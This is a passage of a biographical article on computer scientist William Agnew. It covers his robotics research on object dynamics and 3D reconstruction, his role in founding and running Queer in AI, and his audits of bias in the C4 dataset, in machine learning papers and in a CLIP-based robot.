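# William Agnew: from robotics research at the University of Washington to the study of AI harms at Carnegie Mellon

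## Education and robotics research, 2013–2020

William Agnew, also known as Willie Agnew, is a computer scientist and postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University. He founded Queer in AI, an organization of LGBTQ+ researchers, and he audits the datasets behind AI systems by testing them systematically for bias, harmful content and material taken without permission. In *How Should AI Depict Marginalized Communities?* (2024), Carnegie Mellon presented these audits as the main focus of his work. He trained in a different field, earning his doctorate in a robotics laboratory, and his doctoral papers up to 2020 dealt with how a machine can pick objects out of a scene and act on them. His website still listed 3D vision among his research interests in June 2026.

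Agnew gives the following degrees and posts in his curriculum vitae.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | BS in discrete mathematics, highest honors, Georgia Institute of Technology |
| 2017–2023 | Doctoral study in computer science, University of Washington (MS 2019, PhD 2023) |
| Summer 2020 – summer 2021 | Visiting doctoral student, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 2021–2022 | Research intern, then student researcher, Google Research |
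| 2022 | Research scientist intern in AI ethics, DeepMind, London |
| 2023 onward | Carnegie Bosch postdoctoral fellow, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Fall 2023 – spring 2024 | AI policy consultant, Ada Lovelace Institute |

### Undergraduate research

According to a 2016 conference biography, SC16's *William C. Agnew*, Agnew majored in physics as well as discrete math at Georgia Tech, ran the university's theoretical computer science club, and did research on big data, machine learning, computer systems and information security. He worked with HyunJong Lee, Minsung Jang and others on heat in mobile devices. This work included a short paper on moving an app's work off the phone so that the phone does not have to slow down to stay cool.

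Agnew did his most successful undergraduate project at the University of Chicago, where Kyle Chard and Ian Foster advised him. He was a 2016 student in BigDataX, a research program for undergraduates. Scientists who work with very large files keep them at many storage sites and have to find the right site each time they move something. For *Touring Dataland?*, a poster with Michael Fischer, Agnew wrote rules of thumb for predicting which site a user would want and combined them with a recurrent neural network, a kind of network suited to sequences. On past records from Globus, a service that researchers use to transfer data, the combined system ranked the correct location first 78.2% of the time and in the top three 95.5% of the time. Because the test used past transfers, it did not show whether scientists would have found the suggestions useful. The poster won first place among the 12 undergraduate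 posters accepted to the student research competition at SC16, the 2016 international supercomputing conference.

### The doctorate and the work on objects

Agnew started his PhD in 2017 at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering. His adviser, Siddhartha Srinivasa, had founded the Personal Robotics Lab to develop robots that can handle objects in cluttered, uncertain environments with people nearby. Agnew held a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) fellowship, a US Defense Department award for citizens pursuing doctorates in technical fields. In May 2020 he gave a talk on 3D reconstruction to MIT's computational cognitive science group, and that summer he began a year there as a visiting student.

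Agnew's doctoral research began with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The neural-network versions of the late 2010s needed enormous amounts of practice, partly because they started from raw pixels and almost no assumptions about the world. Agnew and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at Washington, tried adding a prior, which is an assumption built into a learning system before it receives any data. Their prior, borrowed from developmental psychology, was that the world consists of objects that affect one another mainly when they touch. They presented an early version of the work at a workshop in 2018.

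Agnew and Domingos (2020), in *Relevance-Guided Modeling of Object Dynamics for Reinforcement Learning*, defined an object by its behavior as well as its appearance. Their program deliberately cuts video into too many fragments and tracks each one over time. It then merges two fragments at random and retrains its models of motion, immediate reward and future reward. It keeps the merge if the total prediction error falls. For example, two halves of a paddle in a video game move and score together, so merging them makes the game easier to predict, regardless of how they look.

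In tests, the method often needed far less training than standard algorithms, but its results were uneven. In a simulated tabletop game of gathering moving balls, it averaged 103.3 points after 2,000 steps, while a standard algorithm, A2C, averaged 35.3 after 100,000. When the task was to avoid the balls, A2C scored higher, −12.0 to −17.7, although scores varied widely between runs and Agnew and Domingos described this task in their text as a win for their method. On the Atari games Asterix, Breakout and Video Pinball, the method trained for 10,000 steps and beat DQN, a well-known algorithm that had trained for 100 million. On Pong it lost badly, −13.3 to 15.1. Agnew and Domingos also acknowledged that the method requires a lot of computing, since it has to train new models for each candidate merge and store all its past experience.

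### ARM: reconstructing what the camera cannot see

Agnew's larger robotics project also dealt with objects, but focused on their shapes. *Amodal 3D Reconstruction for Robotic Manipulation via Stability and Connectivity* (2020) presents ARM, a system for amodal 3D reconstruction, which is the task of estimating the full three-dimensional shape of an object that is partly hidden from the camera. Agnew wrote the paper with Christopher Xie, Aaron Walsman, Octavian Murad, Caelen Wang, Domingos and Srinivasa.

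A robot with a good 3D model of a bottle can test a grasp in a physics simulator before it moves its arm. Engineers can scan familiar objects in advance, but the robot has to model an unfamiliar one on the spot, perhaps from a single, partly blocked view. Computer vision researchers had already trained networks to do this, and had judged them by visual measures such as Chamfer distance, which averages how far points on the estimated surface lie from the nearest points on the true one. A shape can score well on this measure and still be useless for planning. Suppose a box stands in front of a mustard bottle, and the network reproduces the visible upper part almost perfectly but leaves out the bottom. The score can still be good because most of the points are in the right place, but without a base the simulated bottle topples immediately, and the robot plans its grasp for a falling bottle instead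 of a standing one.

ARM goes from camera image to robot motion in four stages. In the first, segmentation, a network takes a color image with depth measurements and marks which pixels belong to which object. The team used UOIS-Net, which Xie had published in 2019 with Dieter Fox and others. Fox later served on Agnew's dissertation committee.

In the second stage, ARM represents the space around each object as a grid of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The grid has four channels, which mark the visible part of the object, all other objects, voxels seen to be empty, and voxels the camera could not observe. The distinction between empty and unobserved matters because a hidden base can only be in the unobserved voxels. The grid is four times as wide as the visible part of the object, which leaves room for the hidden parts.

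In the third stage, shape estimation, an existing network called GenRe uses the grid to estimate the probability that the object occupies each voxel. ARM converts the likely voxels into a surface, trims surfaces that overlap, and breaks each shape into simpler convex pieces that a simulator can handle. In the last stage, planning, ARM places all the reconstructed objects in the MuJoCo physics simulator, tries out 25 possible short paths at each step, and uses the results to choose the robot's actions.

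The team's main addition was to train the third stage with two priors about physics. Both apply only to voxels hidden from the camera, since the camera data already determine the rest.

The stability prior is the assumption that objects were at rest before the robot touched anything. An object at rest has its center of mass over its base of support. Put another way, for every horizontal direction in which it could tip, some supported point must lie farther out than the center of mass. Let u be the chance that the object has no such support on a given side. Then

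P(stable) = product over directions of (1 − u)

Agnew and colleagues calculate u, the probability that an object is not secure on a given side, by multiplying the probabilities that each possible support fails. A voxel fails as a support if it is not part of the object, if it does not lie beyond the center of mass on that side, or if nothing holds it up. If a side has two possible supports that work with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, they fail with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, so u = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the object is secure on that side with probability 0.9. Without the second support, u would be 0.5.

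Because there are infinitely many horizontal directions, the team used 25 evenly spaced ones and treated them as independent. This is a rough approximation, since one wide foot steadies an object on several sides at once. A value of 0.9 in every direction gives a product of about 0.07, even though the object may be perfectly steady. But training uses the slope of the formula rather than its value, and the slope strongly favors adding a voxel on a side with no support and is almost flat on a side that already has firm support. It also favors any hidden voxel that would help, including ones that are not directly beneath the visible part. A rule that simply extended a column from the visible part down to the table would instead override what the network had learned about the shapes of real objects.

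Enforcing stability alone can produce an object with nothing between its base and its visible top. The connectivity prior therefore assumes that an object is one piece, so that a chain of filled voxels joins any two of its parts. The probability that a particular chain exists is the product of the probabilities of its voxels. If three voxels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the chain's probability is about 0.4, and the easiest way to increase it is to raise the 0.5. Checking every chain between every pair of voxels would be infeasible, so for each voxel the team considered only the most likely chain overall and the most likely one passing through that voxel. Because the method reinforces likely chains over short ones, it tends to fill a gap solidly rather than with a rod one voxel thick.

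### How well ARM worked

Agnew and colleagues trained ARM on simulated tabletops, dropping 5 to 20 objects onto each so that they piled up and leaned on one another. The training scenes used 4,803 object models, and the team held back another 3,368 for testing. On the held-out objects, ARM's reconstructions were 28% better than GenRe's by Chamfer distance, and the gains were largest where most of the object was hidden.

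In a second test, which addressed the toppling problem, the team put each reconstructed scene in the simulator, let gravity act for five seconds and measured how far the objects moved. GenRe's objects often fell or tumbled. Adding the stability prior reduced movement to nearly that of the true shapes. Without the connectivity prior, objects stood up but had large voids in the middle, which often made the robot's attempts to handle them fail. With both priors, the system reconstructed a half-hidden wine glass with a tapered lower part and a tin can as a straight cylinder.

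For the robot tests the team chose 26 objects that had not appeared in training. Fourteen were common household items from a standard research collection, such as a mug and a mustard bottle, and twelve were awkward shapes, among them lamps, glasses and a trophy. The robot had three tasks:

- Grasping: lift the object at least 5 cm off the table.
- Pushing: move it 30 cm to the right and 5 cm forward, ending within 2.5 cm of the target.
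- Rearrangement: grab it and move it 20 cm forward and 20 cm to the left, to the same precision.

Each combination of object and task had 11 levels of visibility, from almost entirely hidden to fully in view, with three scenes per level. This gave 26 × 3 × 11 × 3 = 2,574 tasks.

ARM improved task success by 42% over GenRe. The team also tried extending GenRe's shapes straight down to the table so they could not fall, and ARM beat this cruder method by 25%. If both figures are ratios of success rates, the cruder method alone improved on GenRe by about 14%. So some of ARM's advantage came from giving objects a base, but more came from making that base plausible. The difference was clearest in heavy clutter. When only about a tenth of an object was visible, GenRe's success rate fell to roughly a quarter of its rate on fully visible objects, while ARM's fell to three quarters. The two systems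 performed about the same when almost nothing was hidden, as expected, because ARM's priors act only on hidden regions.

The tests were easier in some ways than working in a real kitchen. The team ran the robot tests in simulation, so the success rates do not include errors from physical cameras, motors and grippers. The team also supplied correct object outlines instead of using the segmentation stage's output, in order to isolate the effect of reconstruction. This was a reasonable way to compare methods, but the scores leave out mistakes in telling one object from another. Agnew and colleagues wrote that performance on heavily obscured objects remained far below what a robot could achieve with the true shapes.

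According to Agnew, the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning chose the paper for a plenary talk, one of 20 selected from 485 papers. Its acknowledgements list an NDSEG fellowship and funding from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, Amazon and Honda, among others.

Agnew's dissertation, *AI Ethics and Critique for Robotics* (2023), is mostly about the harms of AI, but its first technical chapter reprints ARM. Robot manipulation had begun to change by then, and another chapter describes robots that load large pretrained models of images and text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a description. By 2025, researchers were also building large language models into robots.

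## Founding and organizing Queer in AI, 2017–2026

During his robotics doctorate, Agnew also helped start and run Queer in AI, an affinity group for queer researchers. The group holds events at AI conferences, helps students pay for graduate applications, and presses conferences and publishers to treat queer researchers better. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of the group, a case study with member surveys and yearly finances. Its 49 named authors, including Agnew, wrote as organizers of the group, so most of the evidence about Queer in AI comes from the people who ran it.

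### From a meetup to a workshop

Ovalle and colleagues trace Queer in AI to an informal meetup at NeurIPS in 2017. VentureBeat, reporting on a later workshop, dated the meetup to 2016. *Queer in AI Fosters Inclusion in the Research Community*, an article from Agnew's old university, Georgia Tech, supports the 2017 date. According to the article, Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a Georgia Tech graduate working at Google, attended NeurIPS in 2017, realized that the field had no group for queer people, and co-founded one in 2018.

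On his website, Agnew writes that he "founded" Queer in AI in 2018, but in his dissertation he refers to "co-founding" it. The second wording fits the other sources better. Queer in AI calls Lopes a co-founder and Natalia Bilenko, a data scientist, a founding organizer. The MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity* credits Black in AI, whose work the foundation funds, with inspiring several groups, including Queer in AI.

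Agnew was Queer in AI's founding president and chaired its first workshop, held on December 8, 2018, in a Montreal hotel across the street from NeurIPS. The program lists him as opening the morning, followed by talks from Samy Bengio, Lopes and David Vázquez and a coffee break "presented by Google" (Queer in AI, 2018). The group raised $17,500 that year, all from technology companies, including $7,500 from Google. Agnew also served on an advisory board for NeurIPS's diversity and inclusion chairs. In June 2019 he organized a second workshop, at ICML, with Lopes, Bilenko and Andrew McNamara (Queer in AI, 2019). Georgia Tech reported that month that the group's events were drawing 50 to 90 people each.

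### From president to core organizers

For its first two years, Queer in AI had a president and officers. The organizers then gave up this structure, partly because they thought no person or small group could represent such a varied community. They were also concerned about the burden on organizers, because prominent queer activists often face harassment campaigns and the group's volunteers said they had too little time, outside support and recognition.

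Under the decentralized structure, members do most of the organizing on Slack, where any of them can read the discussions and join in. When Ovalle and colleagues wrote, 45 of the 49 active channels were public, and the other four dealt with personal information. The group had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. Volunteers who had been active throughout the previous year could become core organizers. Two paid administrators on one-year terms did much of the routine work. Agnew lists himself as president only in 2018 and as a core organizer from 2019 to 2025.

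Control of Queer in AI's money stayed centralized. The group belongs to oSTEM, a US nonprofit for LGBTQ+ people in science and technology. For security reasons, oSTEM let only one Queer in AI organizer send PayPal payments and required its own chief executive to send every wire transfer. Agnew became oSTEM's vice president for external STEM partnerships in 2018 and still listed the post on his website in June 2026.

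### Workshops and application aid

By the end of 2022, Queer in AI had held 13 workshops and 35 social events. Members already planning to attend a conference usually organized the events there, and experienced organizers mentored newcomers. The group paid speakers, provided live captions and gave some attendees travel money. At NeurIPS in 2020, Agnew moderated a panel about his own field called "What Are We Going to Do About Computer Vision?" In a survey, members rated how welcome they felt on a scale of one to five, averaging 3.38 for AI conferences and 4.16 for Queer in AI workshops. The workshop score is probably too high, since people who disliked the workshops were less likely to stay in touch and answer the survey.

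The largest program by spending helps queer and low-income students apply to graduate school. Applying to one program in North America or parts of Europe typically costs $50 to $150, and with entrance tests, transcripts and language exams, a round of applications can cost over $1,000. Agnew was the program's lead organizer in 2020 and later co-chaired it. The volunteers ask for little documentation and do not try to judge which applicants deserve help. One reason is that the fee waivers universities offer often require paperwork that applicants cannot get, or cannot get without revealing their identity to their families. Ovalle and colleagues give these totals, from which the averages follow:

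| Academic year | Maximum per person | Recipients | Total aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | $750 | 31 | $16,689 | $538 |
| 2021/22 | $1,250 | 81 | $70,607 | $872 |
| 2022/23 (incomplete) | $1,250 | 48 | $40,476 | $843 |

Of the 160 recipients, 46 answered a feedback survey. Most said the money let them apply to more programs, about six more on average, and 40% said it kept them from having to skip groceries or bills. The organizers were uneasy that much of the money ends up with wealthy universities and testing companies, whose fees they consider unjust. But they decided that applicants needed help immediately, and they used their survey data to argue that departments should drop the fees and the GRE, a standardized admissions test.

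### The conference guide and the name checker

When conferences moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, organizers noticed that some registration systems required attendees to give their legal names. This can lead to deadnaming, the use of a transgender person's former name without consent, which can also reveal that they are transgender. Some chat software blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian". A Pranav, Arjun Subramonian, Luca Soldaini, Danica Sutherland and others wrote a guide for conference organizers. It recommends asking for legal names only when necessary, offering inclusive gender categories, explaining how the conference will use the answers, and setting up a quick way to report harassment.

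Ovalle and colleagues describe the guide's adoption as "relatively modest" and acknowledge that it has little detailed advice on disability. Direct pressure seems to have worked better. Queer in AI reports that it helped NeurIPS, ICML and two language-processing conferences revise their registration forms and surveys, sometimes only after it threatened to withdraw its events.

Deadnaming also persists in citations because researchers copy old references long after an author has changed names. Queer in AI built a tool that reads the references in a paper's PDF and looks for closely matching titles in three databases of publications. If a database lists different authors, the tool suggests a correction. It therefore catches both former names and ordinary mistakes, such as a missing co-author, without a list of people who have changed their names. The tool relies on up-to-date databases, so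 the group also campaigned for publishers to process name changes quickly. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society for language processing, added the tool to the checks it runs on final versions of papers.

### Bias bounties

In a bias bounty, a company invites the public to search its AI system for biased or harmful behavior, then scores the submissions against its own rubric. Twitter held one in 2021 for the algorithm that cropped images on its site. Several Queer in AI members took part and found that the rubric missed common harms to queer people. In *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues asked what queer people would want from such a process. Agnew was one of the paper's 13 named authors and helped organize the workshop it was based on, which was held at the 2022 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

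Nine teams of about three to five people took part, six in person and three online. The online teams revised an existing list of AI harms. The in-person teams each chose an AI system, listed the harms it might cause and designed a way to evaluate them. The researchers then sorted the teams' notes into themes. Seven teams discussed misrepresentation by algorithms, six the risks of taking part, five the collection of data that excludes queer people, and four censorship.

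Some objections concerned AI systems in general. One team pointed out that a content filter can miss slurs that only small hate groups use. Another argued that a company that needs to know users' gender should ask instead of guessing. A third warned that even asking could be harmful if, for example, a clothing site used the answer to treat clothes as male or female. Other objections applied to bounties themselves. One team asked, "Whose interests are we optimizing on?" If a company judges severity by how many people report a problem, a harm to a small group will look minor, however serious it is.

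Dennler and colleagues concluded that affected communities should own the bounties and be able to reject a system altogether, not only report its faults. This goes further than the workshop's results. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership, incentives and responsibilities, and each team included a facilitator from the study's organizing group. The participants were also English-speaking conference attendees who knew enough about AI to examine it. The workshop does show that people asked to improve a rubric may object to the process around it, but the case for community ownership depends largely on the organizers' own argument that companies can leave out any criticism they do not want when they set the rules and score the entries.

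### What the organizers said was wrong

In the 2023 case study, Ovalle and colleagues present Queer in AI as an example of participatory design, or designing a system together with the people it will affect. They argue that companies often consult communities briefly and on narrow questions, whereas an organization run by its own members can keep them involved for years and let them set the agenda. Most of their examples are events, aid and publishing rules, so the evidence is stronger that this approach can change a research community than that it can be used to design an AI system. The paper won an award at FAccT in 2023, which Agnew's curriculum vitae lists as a "Best Paper Award" in one place and an "Outstanding Paper Award" in another. His dissertation reprints the study.

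The paper describes the group's failures. Hierarchy remained after the group abolished the presidency, because core organizers and paid administrators still had more knowledge and influence than other members. Newcomers could find it hard to see how decisions were made. All activities required English. Meetings usually suited American and European time zones, and events followed conferences that mostly drew researchers from richer countries. Women, lesbians and transgender people were among those underrepresented as organizers.

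Volunteering also wore people out. In a survey of organizers, 70% said they did not have enough time, and only 25% had received any recognition for the work from a boss or adviser. Past organizers described exhaustion and anxiety. The loose structure contributed, since volunteers had to coordinate projects themselves. According to the paper, disabled and neurodivergent members suffered most. Unpaid work also favors people who can afford to do it, which limits how far a volunteer group can represent its poorest members.

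There is little outside evidence to check this self-assessment against. Georgia Tech and VentureBeat reported on attendance and interviewed or quoted organizers, but did not examine whether the programs worked. An independent study could, for instance, compare aid recipients with similar students who received nothing, or ask people who had left the group why they left.

### Company money and the break with Google

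In 2022 Queer in AI took in about $96,700, of which $78,000 (81%) came from corporate sponsors, $13,700 from donations and $5,000 from a grant. The paper's appendix lists another $10,000 from oSTEM, which would lower the corporate share to 73%. Sponsors could set up recruiting booths, give short talks and see the résumés of members who agreed to share them. Ovalle and colleagues wrote that much of the money came from large technology companies they considered complicit in oppression, and that this called the group's independence into question.

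The group had already given up one of its largest sponsors, Google. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) ended their sponsorship by the company in a joint statement on May 10, 2021. They condemned what they described as Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team, and of April Christina Curley, a recruiter. They argued that Google had undermined both inclusion and critical research, and asked its leaders to meet them. According to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021), none of the three groups had turned down a corporate sponsor before.

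The decision cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year. Donations more than covered the loss in 2021, at about $33,300, but fell to $13,700 the next year. DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, still gave $20,000 in both 2021 and 2022. The statement applied to sponsorship but not employment. Lopes worked at Google Brain, and Agnew began an internship at Google Research that summer.

The group had enough savings to turn down some funding. It carried $174,000 into 2022, and the published figures imply that it still had more than $170,000 at year's end, enough for well over a year of spending at the 2022 rate. Without corporate sponsors, though, its income that year would have covered less than a third of its costs.

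### Activity since 2023

The detailed accounts, which end in 2022, show about $475,000 in income, including oSTEM's contributions. Agnew reports a $50,000 grant from the Ford Foundation in 2023 and more than $650,000 raised for Queer in AI between 2018 and 2024. His total implies at least $175,000 more in 2023 and 2024, but it does not show how much of that came from companies.

Queer in AI remained active through 2025. It held a workshop at NAACL, a language-processing conference. *Queer in AI Workshop (QueerInAI)* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research in the field, lists six papers from that year's proceedings. In December it held another workshop at NeurIPS in San Diego, and NeurIPS (2025) also announced a joint event in Mexico City with Latinx in ML and Women in ML. Black in AI, by contrast, paused its NeurIPS workshop and travel grants that year to review its programs (Black in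 AI, *BAI’s NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program*, 2025).

The bias bounty work also led to *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), on which Agnew is not a named author. For the paper, 16 queer researchers at EurIPS 2025, a European conference, examined four kinds of AI work: therapy chatbots for queer youth, chatbots funded by personalized advertising, the moderation of sexual images, and the labeling of hateful content by human workers. Each group of four had 30 minutes to list possible harms and trace them back to decisions made during development. The groups found problems that arose well before the finished product. For image moderation, they thought the most important decision was who defined "sexually explicit." They also noted that a chatbot may be the safer choice for someone who cannot see a therapist without being exposed, so they disagreed with a simple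 case against therapy chatbots.

All four groups traced harms to the way developers had defined the problem and collected data. Pranav and colleagues caution that the shared worksheet may have steered the groups toward similar answers. The experiment also had no conventional audit for comparison, so it could not show that community members find harms that other auditors miss.

Some members have taken the group's organizing model into neighboring fields. Several, including Subramonian, helped organize *Common Ground* (2026), a session at that year's FAccT. A newer group, Queer in Robotics, coordinates through Queer in AI's Slack and invited submissions for a workshop at ICRA, a major robotics conference (Queer in Robotics, 2026).

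In February 2024, NIST, the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, named Queer in AI among the first members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, alongside universities, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Palantir (NIST, 2024). In May 2026, NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to include innovation, investment and the economic benefits of AI. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amended agreement (NIST, 2026). Queer in AI is still on the NIST member list of October 20, 2026, which suggests that the group signed, although the list does not give the status of each agreement.

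The planned work includes templates for documenting datasets and models, which is close to the group's interest in auditing. It also includes a project with a US intelligence research agency to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis, which is awkward for an organization that objects to AI surveillance. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed text and requires them to submit drafts of outside pieces, such as op-eds, to NIST for clearance before publication.

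## The move to auditing and criticizing AI, 2020–2023

Agnew began criticizing AI research while he was still publishing on robots. In 2020, the year of the ARM paper, he organized a series of anti-racism workshops for University of Washington roboticists, according to his curriculum vitae. That December he helped run two workshops at NeurIPS, one on how machines represent objects and the other, Resistance AI, on who gains power from AI.

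The Resistance AI workshop took place online on December 11, 2020. NeurIPS's *Resistance AI Workshop* (2020) lists 14 organizers, including Agnew, Lopes of Queer in AI, and Pratyusha Kalluri of Stanford, who later became Agnew's co-author. The organizers argued that AI research was concentrating power in governments and companies, and that NeurIPS had no venue for discussing why. On the workshop's website, they promised to invite mostly Black women and Indigenous speakers and to waive registration fees for as many people as possible (Resistance AI Workshop, 2020). Panels alternated with group exercises, including one in which attendees worked out tactics and commitments. Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in cognitive science, spoke on the first panel with Timnit Gebru. The MacArthur Foundation gave the workshop $5,000.

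Over the next three years Agnew worked on four studies of AI. Two are audits, one of a text dataset and one of a robot system. The other two, with Birhane and Kalluri, are critical AI research. In his dissertation, Agnew distinguishes research on whether and how a dataset or model is biased from critical AI research, which examines why people built it, who benefits and who gets hurt.

### The C4 audit

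In 2021, Agnew co-wrote *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* with Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap, Ana Marasović, Margaret Mitchell and others. The paper is about C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of English web text for training language models. C4's creators had filtered an April 2019 snapshot of the web down to 365 million pages. They published the code for rebuilding the corpus, but running it cost thousands of dollars. Agnew's team released a copy that anyone could download and examined its contents and what the filters had removed. The paper lists Queer in AI among the team's affiliations.

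Google's patent site supplied more of C4's text than any other website. Some of those patents were machine translations, so models trained on C4 learned partly from machine-written English. The team also found material in C4 from tests used to score language models. In the text-generation tests it checked, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers appeared in C4 almost word for word, so a model could score well by repeating its training data.

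One filter deleted any page containing even one word from a blocklist originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The sizes of the datasets with and without this filter imply that it removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed.

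To see what the filter had caught, the team sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics, though pages on such subjects can also be abusive. Among deleted pages, the team judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages mentioning these words were therefore the kind of material the filter was meant to remove, but it also deleted many ordinary ones, including pages about same-sex marriage.

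The filter also removed 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those it classified as White-aligned English. The software had learned dialects from tweets. If it associated swear words with African American English, it would have put more of the removed pages in that category and exaggerated the gap.

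The audit's main weakness is that the team did not compare a model trained with the deleted text to one trained without it. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would work poorly on text by and about minorities, but did not measure this. They did test an existing model trained on C4, using questions such as which of two people was a bad driver. Its answers favored Jewish people over Arab people, and C4 also had a higher share of positive words near "Jewish" than near "Arab". The team acknowledged that they had not shown that one caused the other. They still recommended that developers stop using blocklists and document what their filters remove. The case for documentation does not depend on experiments with models.

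### What machine learning papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* came out in 2021 and won an award at FAccT in 2022. Its six authors, Birhane, Kalluri, Dallas Card, Agnew, Ravit Dotan and Michelle Bao, contributed equally. They wanted to test the idea that machine learning research is neutral by examining what its most influential papers present as good.

In the version that Agnew reprints in his dissertation, the team studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added values as they found them, ending with 59. They also rated how far each paper connected its work to a social need and recorded whether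 it discussed possible harm.

Only 15% of the papers justified their work by connecting it to a social need, and 1% discussed possible harm. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), a separate paper that summarizes the study, reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. The share of papers with corporate authors rose from 24% in 2008–2009 to 55% in 2018–2019, and the share with authors from the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%.

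Two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their agreement shows roughly how much the results depended on the reader. They agreed 87% of the time about which values were present, but most values are absent from most sentences, so two readers would often agree by chance. A measure that corrects for this gave only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same kind of measure gave 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for possible harm, so the 15% and 1% figures are more reliable than the detailed list of values.

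The sample is a more serious limit, because the most cited papers may differ from ordinary ones. The team replied that it chose them deliberately, since they show what the field rewards and what other researchers imitate. That is a good reason, but the percentages still do not describe machine learning research as a whole. The papers also date from before NeurIPS and ICML introduced ethics reviews, which were in place by 2021 and 2022.

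The team also argued that researchers define their leading values in ways that generally concentrate power, which is harder to establish than a count. Efficiency, for example, can help a large company serve more users, but it can also let a small laboratory run a model it could not otherwise afford. Agnew and Kalluri had helped organize a workshop that took the same view of AI research in December 2020, so they came to the question with a prior view. The best safeguard is that the team published all its annotations, so skeptics can check its interpretations.

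The team argued that people had to do the reading because keyword searches and simple classifiers missed too much. Later researchers tried to automate the task in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025). Their approach can cover more fields, but it used only abstracts, and they proposed extending it to introductions and full papers.

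### Google and DeepMind

Agnew started at Google Research soon after the values paper appeared. The next year, at DeepMind, he worked on AI ethics and on science, technology and society, a field that studies how social forces shape research. The DeepMind job is the first on his curriculum vitae with "ethics" in the title. He does not describe his projects at either company in the curriculum vitae, but he lists *Representation in AI Evaluations*, a 2023 FAccT paper with Stevie Bergman, Lisa Anne Hendricks, William Isaac and others at DeepMind.

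During his internships, Agnew worked for the kind of company whose growing role in research he had just helped measure, so it would be too simple to describe him as a critic working from outside the industry.

### Robots and faces

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022) combined Agnew's two fields, robotics and the study of AI harms. He and Andrew Hundt contributed equally, and their co-authors were Vicky Zeng, Severin Kacianka and Matthew Gombolay. They asked whether a robot would act on the biases of a model it used to recognize things.

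The model was CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the internet. It compares pictures with text by converting both into lists of numbers. Several robotics groups had used it to connect spoken or written instructions to objects, although OpenAI had warned that deploying it without testing it for the specific task could be harmful. Hundt, Agnew and their colleagues tested CLIPort, which combines CLIP with a system that determines where a robot arm should pick things up and put them down.

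In each simulated trial, the arm faced two blocks and an open box. Every side of a block showed the same passport-style photograph, and the two people pictured differed in race, gender or both. The 597 photographs came from a research collection whose subjects had described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or white, and as male or female. The robot received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box," and could make up to three moves. The team ran 1.3 million trials.

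The robot put men's faces in the box more often than women's. The paper's text gives rounded rates of 50% and 40%, but its figures for individual groups imply an average gap of about 7 percentage points. The widest gap, 11.7 points, was between Asian men and Black women. Differences were statistically significant for 27 of the 28 pairs of groups; the exception was white men and Asian men. The team counted any significant difference as a malignant stereotype, which is a loose standard because with 1.3 million trials even a tiny difference can be significant.

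The results for particular commands are better evidence of stereotyping. The team separated them from the robot's general preference for some faces by adjusting for how often it chose white men and then comparing each command with "pack the person block." The robot chose Black men about 10% more often when the command included "criminal" and Latino men about 10% more often when the command included "janitor." It was less likely to choose women of any group for "doctor" and more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker."

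These commands have no correct answer, since a photograph cannot show whether someone is a criminal or a doctor. The team therefore counted refusal as correct. The robot succeeded in 33% of trials by this measure, probably because it failed to move a block in those trials, since the team also wrote that no existing method could refuse such instructions outright. A robot with its emergency stop pressed would succeed in every trial, so the measure cannot be used to identify a good robot.

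The comparison between groups does not have this problem. When no block is correct, the person pictured should make no difference, so a consistent pattern is evidence that the robot is responding to race, gender or something in the photographs associated with them. The test cannot show how often this would affect people in a real warehouse or home, where most commands would be about objects. The team replied that safety engineers should stop and investigate when a system fails any check, including one in simulation. This is a strong argument against putting the robot near people, but it does not justify the paper's claim to have shown "definitively" that robots act out stereotypes at scale.

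The team also acknowledged that it tested only one robot system, used American racial categories and had no photographs of people identified as nonbinary. Later work on robots that use language models, including *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), refers to the study.

### From vision papers to surveillance patents

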